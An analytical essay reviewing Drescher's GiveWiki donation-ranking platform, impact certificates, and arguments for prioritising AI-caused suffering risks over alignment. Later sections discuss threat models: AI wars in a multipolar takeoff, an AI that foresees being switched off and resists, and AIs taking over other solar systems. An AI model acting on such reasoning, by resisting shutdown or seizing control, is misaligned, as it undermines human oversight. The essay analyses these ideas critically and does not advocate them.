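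This was a serious problem for a site meant to find what the large funders miss. Drescher admitted that the top three were little more than "popular among EA-aligned grantmakers". For less orthodox choices, they suggested Pour Demain, the Center for Reducing Suffering and the Center on Long-Term Risk, Drescher's former employer. All three had a support score of 209. Professional grantmakers contributed little or nothing to the first two scores, but Open Philanthropy accounted for 29% of the Center on Long-Term Risk's score and Tallinn for 10%.

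The top twenty-two projects had very similar scores, between 186 and 213, and Drescher thought the tenth was probably hardly worse than the first. They found this plausible because nobody can be very confident about which approaches to AI safety will work.

Scores dropped steeply after the 22nd project, and a commenter asked why. Drescher checked the projects on either side of the gap and concluded that the 90% rule was responsible. Many projects below the gap had received money from one highly ranked donor and almost nobody else, so GiveWiki ignored that donor. The drop reflected a lack of data about the projects and didn't mean they were worse.

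The rule is understandable, since without it one rich donor could put any project at the top. But it also hides the projects the site was built to find. Other donors would most like to know about a project when a donor with an excellent record has discovered it and nobody else has heard of it, and at that point the donation doesn't count. In the example above, Asha's early donation becomes visible only after Bruno has found the project too.

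### Interested donors and actual users

To attract knowledgeable donors, the team published the combined budgets of people who wanted recommendations. At the time of the talk, 38 people had registered, with $391,000 a year between them. The total later rose to $614,401 and, by the end of 2023, to more than $700,000 from over 50 donors.

GiveWiki had not moved any of this money. When the total was $614,401, Drescher told donors that registering their donations might redirect some fraction of it, "probably < 10%", which would be at most about $61,000. Users could also record that they had followed GiveWiki's ranking, so that the team could track its influence, but Drescher gave no total for these donations.

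The figures Drescher did report suggest that it was very small. Over about a year, they contacted more than 500 people and got around 50 expressions of interest. The first ten or so came from friends, and after that roughly one cold email in 50 succeeded. Only five of the interested donors answered a feedback survey, and none of them had used the platform. Drescher was "quite sad that it hasn't caught on".

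A commenter suspected that too few people had heard of the site and suggested more cold emails and presentations. Drescher conceded that nobody on the team was a marketing expert, but said they had already tried both, along with a newsletter, an explainer video and a mention in the newsletter of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Drescher thought the problem was that AI safety had too few individual donors, and that the few there were could easily find good projects among the people they knew, so they never needed to search.

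This fits the site's own results. If the tenth project is hardly worse than the first, a donor who already knows a respectable project gains little from consulting a ranking. Donors with money but no contacts in the field would have gained the most, but they were also the hardest for Drescher to reach. Even if everyone who registered had followed the recommendations, they would have given less in total than a single $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

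Drescher planned to keep the site running in case AI safety became mainstream or "another billionaire funder pops up". The team stopped posting about it after the December 2023 recommendations.

### The market that had buyers

Meanwhile, Alexander was trying something closer to the original idea. He had run into the problem it was meant to solve when his small grants programme, ACX Grants, received 656 applications in 2021. He wrote in *ACX Grants Results* (2021) that he rejected some only because he couldn't find anyone qualified to evaluate them.

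From March to October 2023, Alexander and a charity platform called Manifund tested impact certificates in a round that paid out $31,000 to 18 forecasting projects. He had promised at least $20,000 for successful work, and he and four other judges decided what each project had been worth. Some projects collapsed and their investors lost everything, while others did far better than investors had predicted. Alexander thought the round went fine but wasn't a resounding success. One of Manifund's organisers agreed, gave it six out of ten, and wanted to let non-accredited investors take part.

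The second ACX Grants round, in early 2024, did this by removing private profit. Applicants who hadn't received a grant could sell shares in their projects, and five funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were possible buyers. Someone who invested $100 in a project that doubled in value would have $200, but could only give it to charity. The buyers were to value the projects at the end of 2024. In *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), Alexander praised Manifund and its certificate platform as a spin-off of one of his most successful grants, but this doesn't show how much the 2024 investors got back.

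Manifund and Drescher's team had both given up private profit, which the law made difficult, and instead rewarded good judgement with influence over charitable money. But a successful investor on Manifund could expect money to give away if one of the five funders bought the shares, while a successful donor on GiveWiki had already spent the $100 and could only hope that somebody would follow their example.

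## Why does Drescher put AI-caused suffering first?

In May 2023, while building the platform that became GiveWiki, Drescher asked readers of LessWrong, a forum on AI and rationality, "Why are we so complacent about AI hell?" Drescher thought an impartial altruist should put preventing s-risks from AI first, above alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want. Effective altruists usually compare problems by asking how much is at stake, how much difference extra work would make and how few people are already doing it. Drescher thought s-risks ranked above alignment on all three. They described the post as "quick-and-dirty", and its figures are guesses.

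### How much worse is suffering?

Suffering matters to Drescher many orders of magnitude more than bliss. They imagined accepting one second of extreme suffering in return for ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300 million. Drescher admitted that this ratio was "highly unstable" and changed with the details of the trade.

Drescher also treats creating new beings differently from helping those who exist. Their five-part series *Welfare Biology and AI* (2026) opens with a quiz on such questions, which they also answer themselves. They would prefer ten billion beings with deeply fulfilling lives to 100 trillion whose lives are barely worth living. They feel closest to antifrustrationism, which they describe as wanting to prevent lives of suffering without having a strong duty to create happy ones.

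Taken at face value, the ratio alone would justify putting s-risks first. One chance in 300 million of a hell would cancel out the near certainty of a utopia of the same size and length, so an empty future would be better than almost any other. But Drescher wrote that the factor needn't be so big, and that even utilitarians who lean somewhat towards happiness might prioritize s-risks, because the work is tractable and few people do it.

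How bad a future of astronomical suffering has to be for s-risks to come first depends on the odds. Suppose a good future is worth 1, an empty one 0 and one of astronomical suffering −w, and that misaligned AI has, say, a 50% chance of causing extinction. Removing a hundredth of that extinction risk gains 0.005. Removing a hundredth of an s-risk with probability p gains 0.01 × p × w, if the future is empty instead. The two gains are equal when w = 0.5/p. If an extra person achieves ten times as much in the smaller field of s-risk work, w can be ten times smaller.

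| Chance of an s-risk | Break-even w | Break-even w if an extra person achieves ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 50 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 50 |

Drescher put the chance at 0.1–10%. At 10%, someone could agree with Drescher even if they thought a hell was only half as bad as a utopia is good. At 0.1%, they would have to think it was 50 times as bad, even on the generous assumption in the last column.

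That assumption reflects Drescher's guess that about a tenth as many people worked on s-risks from AI as on alignment. As groups working on these s-risks, Drescher named the Center on Long-Term Risk, to some extent the Center for Reducing Suffering, and perhaps others whose work might help incidentally. They hoped to recruit people from outside both fields instead of taking them from alignment. But a newcomer has more effect in a small field only if there is useful work for them to start on. One commenter thought Drescher would do better to tell readers what to do next week than to ask why they weren't obsessed with the topic.

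Other readers tried to answer the question. One cares mostly about the amount of good experience in the world and thinks about s-risks only when they would affect nearly everyone. Another avoids the subject because of past trauma related to pain, and suspects that a few alignment researchers do the same.

### Would AIs go to war?

In 2023 Drescher was mainly worried about wars between AIs. Drescher thought there was perhaps a 90% chance of a multipolar takeoff, in which several AI systems become very powerful at around the same time, and that an s-risk was 1–10% as likely as such a takeoff. Multiplying these guesses gives a 0.9–9% chance of an s-risk, so the bottom of Drescher's final range is about nine times too low to match them.

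The 90% was based on the quite slow step from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4, which suggested a takeoff lasting months or years, not minutes. This guess has held up so far. In the last part of *Welfare Biology and AI* (2026), Drescher writes that a multipolar takeoff is already under way, since several companies are developing increasingly capable systems and none has a decisive advantage.

The 1–10% estimate matters more and has less support. Drescher argued that a single failure of coordination could start a war, and that an AI with just 1% of the others' power might be enough to cause one. But a war wouldn't necessarily be an s-risk, because it could end quickly or destroy only things that can't suffer. Astronomical suffering would require something more, such as an AI that threatens to torture simulated people because its rival cares about them, and then does it. If a third of multipolar takeoffs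 led to war, and one in 30 of those wars led to suffering on that scale, the chance of an s-risk from such a takeoff would be about 1%, but nobody has data for either fraction.

### An escrow for AIs

Drescher thought these wars would be easier to prevent than misalignment. People who try to align an AI want it to have something like human values, so they oppose nearly every other set of values it could have. Drescher called this "an adversarial game that we're almost sure to lose", in which humans have only a head start of a decade or two. But almost any AI would want to adopt a good way of avoiding war.

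A commenter asked whether Drescher hoped to find an argument for human values that every AI would accept. Drescher said no and compared the idea to escrow, where a third party holds the goods until both traders have delivered. Two people who don't trust each other may fight instead of trading, and one of them may be killed. Escrow lets them trade and both survive, whatever their goals.

AIs this clever could presumably invent their own escrow, but Drescher answers that humans are here first and can publish solutions now, in text that future AIs will learn from. That would give those AIs a convention to coordinate on. This makes sense because intelligence alone doesn't settle which of several good conventions to use, just as two excellent drivers will still crash if one keeps to the left and the other to the right.

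But escrow needs a third party that neither trader can rob, and two superintelligences may not be able to find one. Almost all the AIs also have to take part. If there are 20 powerful AIs and each independently has a 95% chance of adopting the convention, the chance that they all do is 36%. Drescher says one weak holdout could ruin the peace, and an AI that profits from making threats has a reason to hold out. One commenter thought the most important work on s-risks might be research by someone called Diffractor on bargaining that resists threats, though the commenter hadn't evaluated it thoroughly.

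Drescher also compared alignment to hitting the centre of a target, and s-risk work to not killing the people next to you at the shooting range. The second is certainly easier, but someone who was going to miss those people anyway gains nothing by practising. The value of extra s-risk work depends on how much it would lower the chance of an s-risk, and the comparison shows only that this chance may already be low.

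Two years later, in *Beyond Control*, Drescher (2025) discussed a more concrete proposal of the same kind, for relations between AIs and humans. It comes from *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026), which Drescher read before the Virginia Law Review published it. They think that humans and an AI with different goals are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace. Humans want to switch off an AI that uses resources for goals they don't share, and the AI foresees this and resists. Fines don't deter an AI that already expects to be deleted. A right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, because humans would only lose by granting it and the AI would doubt that they meant to honour it.

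*AI Rights for Human Safety* instead proposes giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI could then sell a cancer cure for computing power, and both the AI and humans would lose by going to war. An AI that owned property would also have a reason to fear fines.

The commenter tobycrisford asked why an AI should trust these rights any more than the others, when humans could pass a law to confiscate its wealth. Drescher replied that the two scholars had modelled this and, if Drescher remembered correctly, humans would have gained so much after 1,661 rounds of trade that confiscation would be self-defeating. Drescher conceded that mutual hostility was probably still an equilibrium, and added that blockchains can make property hard to seize.

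This answers only part of the question. Suppose trade with AIs is worth $1 trillion a year to humans, who value each year's gains 5% less than the previous year's. All future trade is then worth about $20 trillion to them, and once the AIs own more than that, humans gain more by confiscating the AIs' property than by continuing to trade. So giving AIs property, and with it something to lose, also gives humans a reason to take it, unless the gains from trade grow just as fast. Trade also lasts only if the AIs keep needing humans, and an AI that can build its own computers has little reason to buy computing power from anyone.

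### Worms, simulations and an AI's values

Wars play a smaller part in Drescher's 2026 writing. *Welfare Biology and AI* is mostly about very small animals, such as the roughly 4.89 × 10²⁰ nematodes (tiny worms) in the world's soil. Drescher thinks there is something like a 7% chance that nematodes are sentient, 30% for mites and springtails, and 50% or more for ants. Drescher would like fewer of these short-lived animals to be born, as long as achieving this doesn't cause additional suffering.

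Readers questioned the evidence. Drescher had cited the researcher Vasco Grilo for the claim that the charities recommended by GiveWell, which mainly looks for ways to help poor people, affect soil animals about 90,000 times as much as they affect humans. Grilo replied that his views had changed and that his estimates now ranged from about a hundred-thousandth to 10.9 billion times, depending on how an animal's welfare varies with its number of neurons. Drescher said they would avoid the precise figure. Another commenter wrote that most people who work on wild animal welfare now think it is too early to say whether the animals' lives are bad on balance. Drescher replied that even if the total were positive, they wouldn't favour producing so many offspring. This follows from antifrustrationism, but it won't persuade people who don't already lean towards that view.

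A superintelligent AI could make all of this irrelevant. Drescher thinks it might surround the Sun with solar collectors within decades, which would leave Earth dark and frozen. The AI could prevent this with little effort by briefly moving collectors aside when they were about to pass between Earth and the Sun. The gap would take up only about one part in two billion of the collecting area. Whether the AI did this would depend on its goals.

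With that much energy, the AI might also replay evolution to learn what values intelligent species tend to develop, and so predict other AIs that it may have to fight or trade with. Drescher estimates how much computation it would take to simulate the last 500 million years. About 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any moment, so the simulation has to cover some 10⁴¹ neuron-seconds. At 10⁷ calculations per neuron-second, one replay takes 10⁴⁸ calculations. Drescher assumes that the collectors could power 10⁴² calculations per second, and concludes that a replay would take about three weeks. (At room temperature, the efficiency they assume gives closer to 10⁴¹ calculations per second, so a few months is more realistic.) A million replays would contain as much animal life as 500 trillion years of the present biosphere.

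Drescher presents this as the high end. An AI whose only goal was to learn how civilisations turn out could simulate a few thousand people in detail and the rest roughly, and the suffering might then be no greater than on Earth today. The arithmetic shows that an AI could have enough computing power for the replays, but not that it would choose to run a million of them or that simulated worms would feel anything.

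The AI's own programs might suffer too. Drescher suspects that a nematode's pain is like that of a very advanced meditator, who gets the signal but has no sense of self to amplify it. Drescher thinks the same could be true of today's AI systems that learn from rewards and penalties. For example, a coding agent with an impossible task might keep receiving penalties it can't avoid. Drescher leaves open whether this is suffering at all, and thinks that for now there would be very little of it compared with what invertebrates go through.

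None of these dangers requires a war. A single AI without rivals could replay evolution, and an escrow service would not protect the worms from suffering. So Drescher now puts much more weight on an AI's values, and writes that getting them right may be "the single highest-leverage intervention point" in the whole series. They want developers to train AIs to avoid killing humans and to minimise all suffering, including that of animals and digital minds. But this is alignment with a different target, so Drescher's 2023 reasons for thinking alignment nearly hopeless also apply to it. Drescher's answer is that developers may only have to start the process, because AIs would have their own reasons to continue it.

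### Cooperating with distant strangers

Those reasons come from evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that in a very large universe, one's own cooperation is evidence that similar distant agents cooperate too, which gives a reason to serve their values as well. For example, suppose a person and their near-copy are in separate rooms, and each can pay $1 to give the other $3. Whatever the copy does, the person is $1 better off keeping the dollar, so they should keep it under causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about. But near-copies think alike. If there is a 90% chance that both choose the same, the person can expect $1.70 if they pay and 30 cents if they don't. On this evidential reasoning, paying is better whenever the chance of a match is above two-thirds.

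ECL extends this to agents who are too far away to ever communicate with us. Most of them resemble us much less than a copy would, but if there are enough of them, even weak correlations add up. *Self-Similarity Experiment* (Drescher, 2020) illustrates the idea with two groups of donors who rarely talk to each other. Each has its favourite charities, but both are even more enthusiastic about a fictional "Uncontroversial Missions Force". If each group leaves the funding to the other, the Force runs short of money. Once the groups realise that they reason alike, each can pay half.

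Drescher then compared their own choices five years apart to try to measure how alike two minds are. They took positions from 20 games of the board game Othello that they had played in 2015 and chose the moves again in 2020. Across 144 positions, with nine legal moves on average, they picked the same move 57% of the time. Some of this agreement came from skill. Drescher found a best move in 62% of the positions in 2015 and 54% in 2020, so they would have found one both times in about a third of the positions even if the two sets of choices had been unrelated. Tobias Baumann, whose test with chess gave Drescher the idea, matched his own past move in 10 of 25 positions.

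If people differ this much from their past selves, they presumably differ more from strangers, and ECL needs a very large universe to make up for it. An infinite universe would be large enough, but it may already contain infinite happiness and infinite suffering, in which case nothing anyone does changes the total. Drescher hoped some finite size would be enough, but didn't work out how large.

If ECL is right, Drescher expects a superintelligent AI to serve the compromise that all the cooperating agents would reach if they could meet and bargain, rather than just pursue its own values. Its own values would then matter mostly as one sample of the values that exist. More powerful agents would presumably get more weight, since they would do better without a deal than weaker ones, but how much more depends on the bargaining rule.

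Drescher thinks this compromise is likely to include a dislike of suffering. Nearly all agents that learn from rewards and penalties try to avoid their own suffering. Concern for others is less universal, but Drescher argues that it tends to go with intelligence in species that help raise each other's young, and that AIs trained on human data might pick it up. Agents with simple values are also easier to predict, which makes them easier to cooperate with. Drescher concludes that AIs might converge on a rule against creating new suffering, and might even give up replaying evolution because their distant partners would object. Developers could encourage this by training AIs to care about suffering and value cooperation.

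But many of those who dislike suffering also want new happy lives to exist. If nine partners in ten want this, they would presumably settle for new lives with much less suffering rather than for no new lives. Drescher calls their own rule only "a plausible candidate" and accepts that other ways of bargaining would give other results. Drescher also argues that AIs could follow the rule and still take over other solar systems to stop life from evolving there. Many people would regard that as a catastrophe, and it is hard to see why they, or aliens like them, would agree to it.

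AIs may not reason this way. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi, a Chinese AI model, on games like the one with the near-copy. They asked it 20 times whether it is irrational to cooperate with one's twin. It never answered yes before the training, but did so 18 times afterwards. It still never answered yes when they asked whether LessWrong, where most people favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in this game. A developer could therefore train an AI out of the reasoning Drescher is counting on, perhaps without meaning to.
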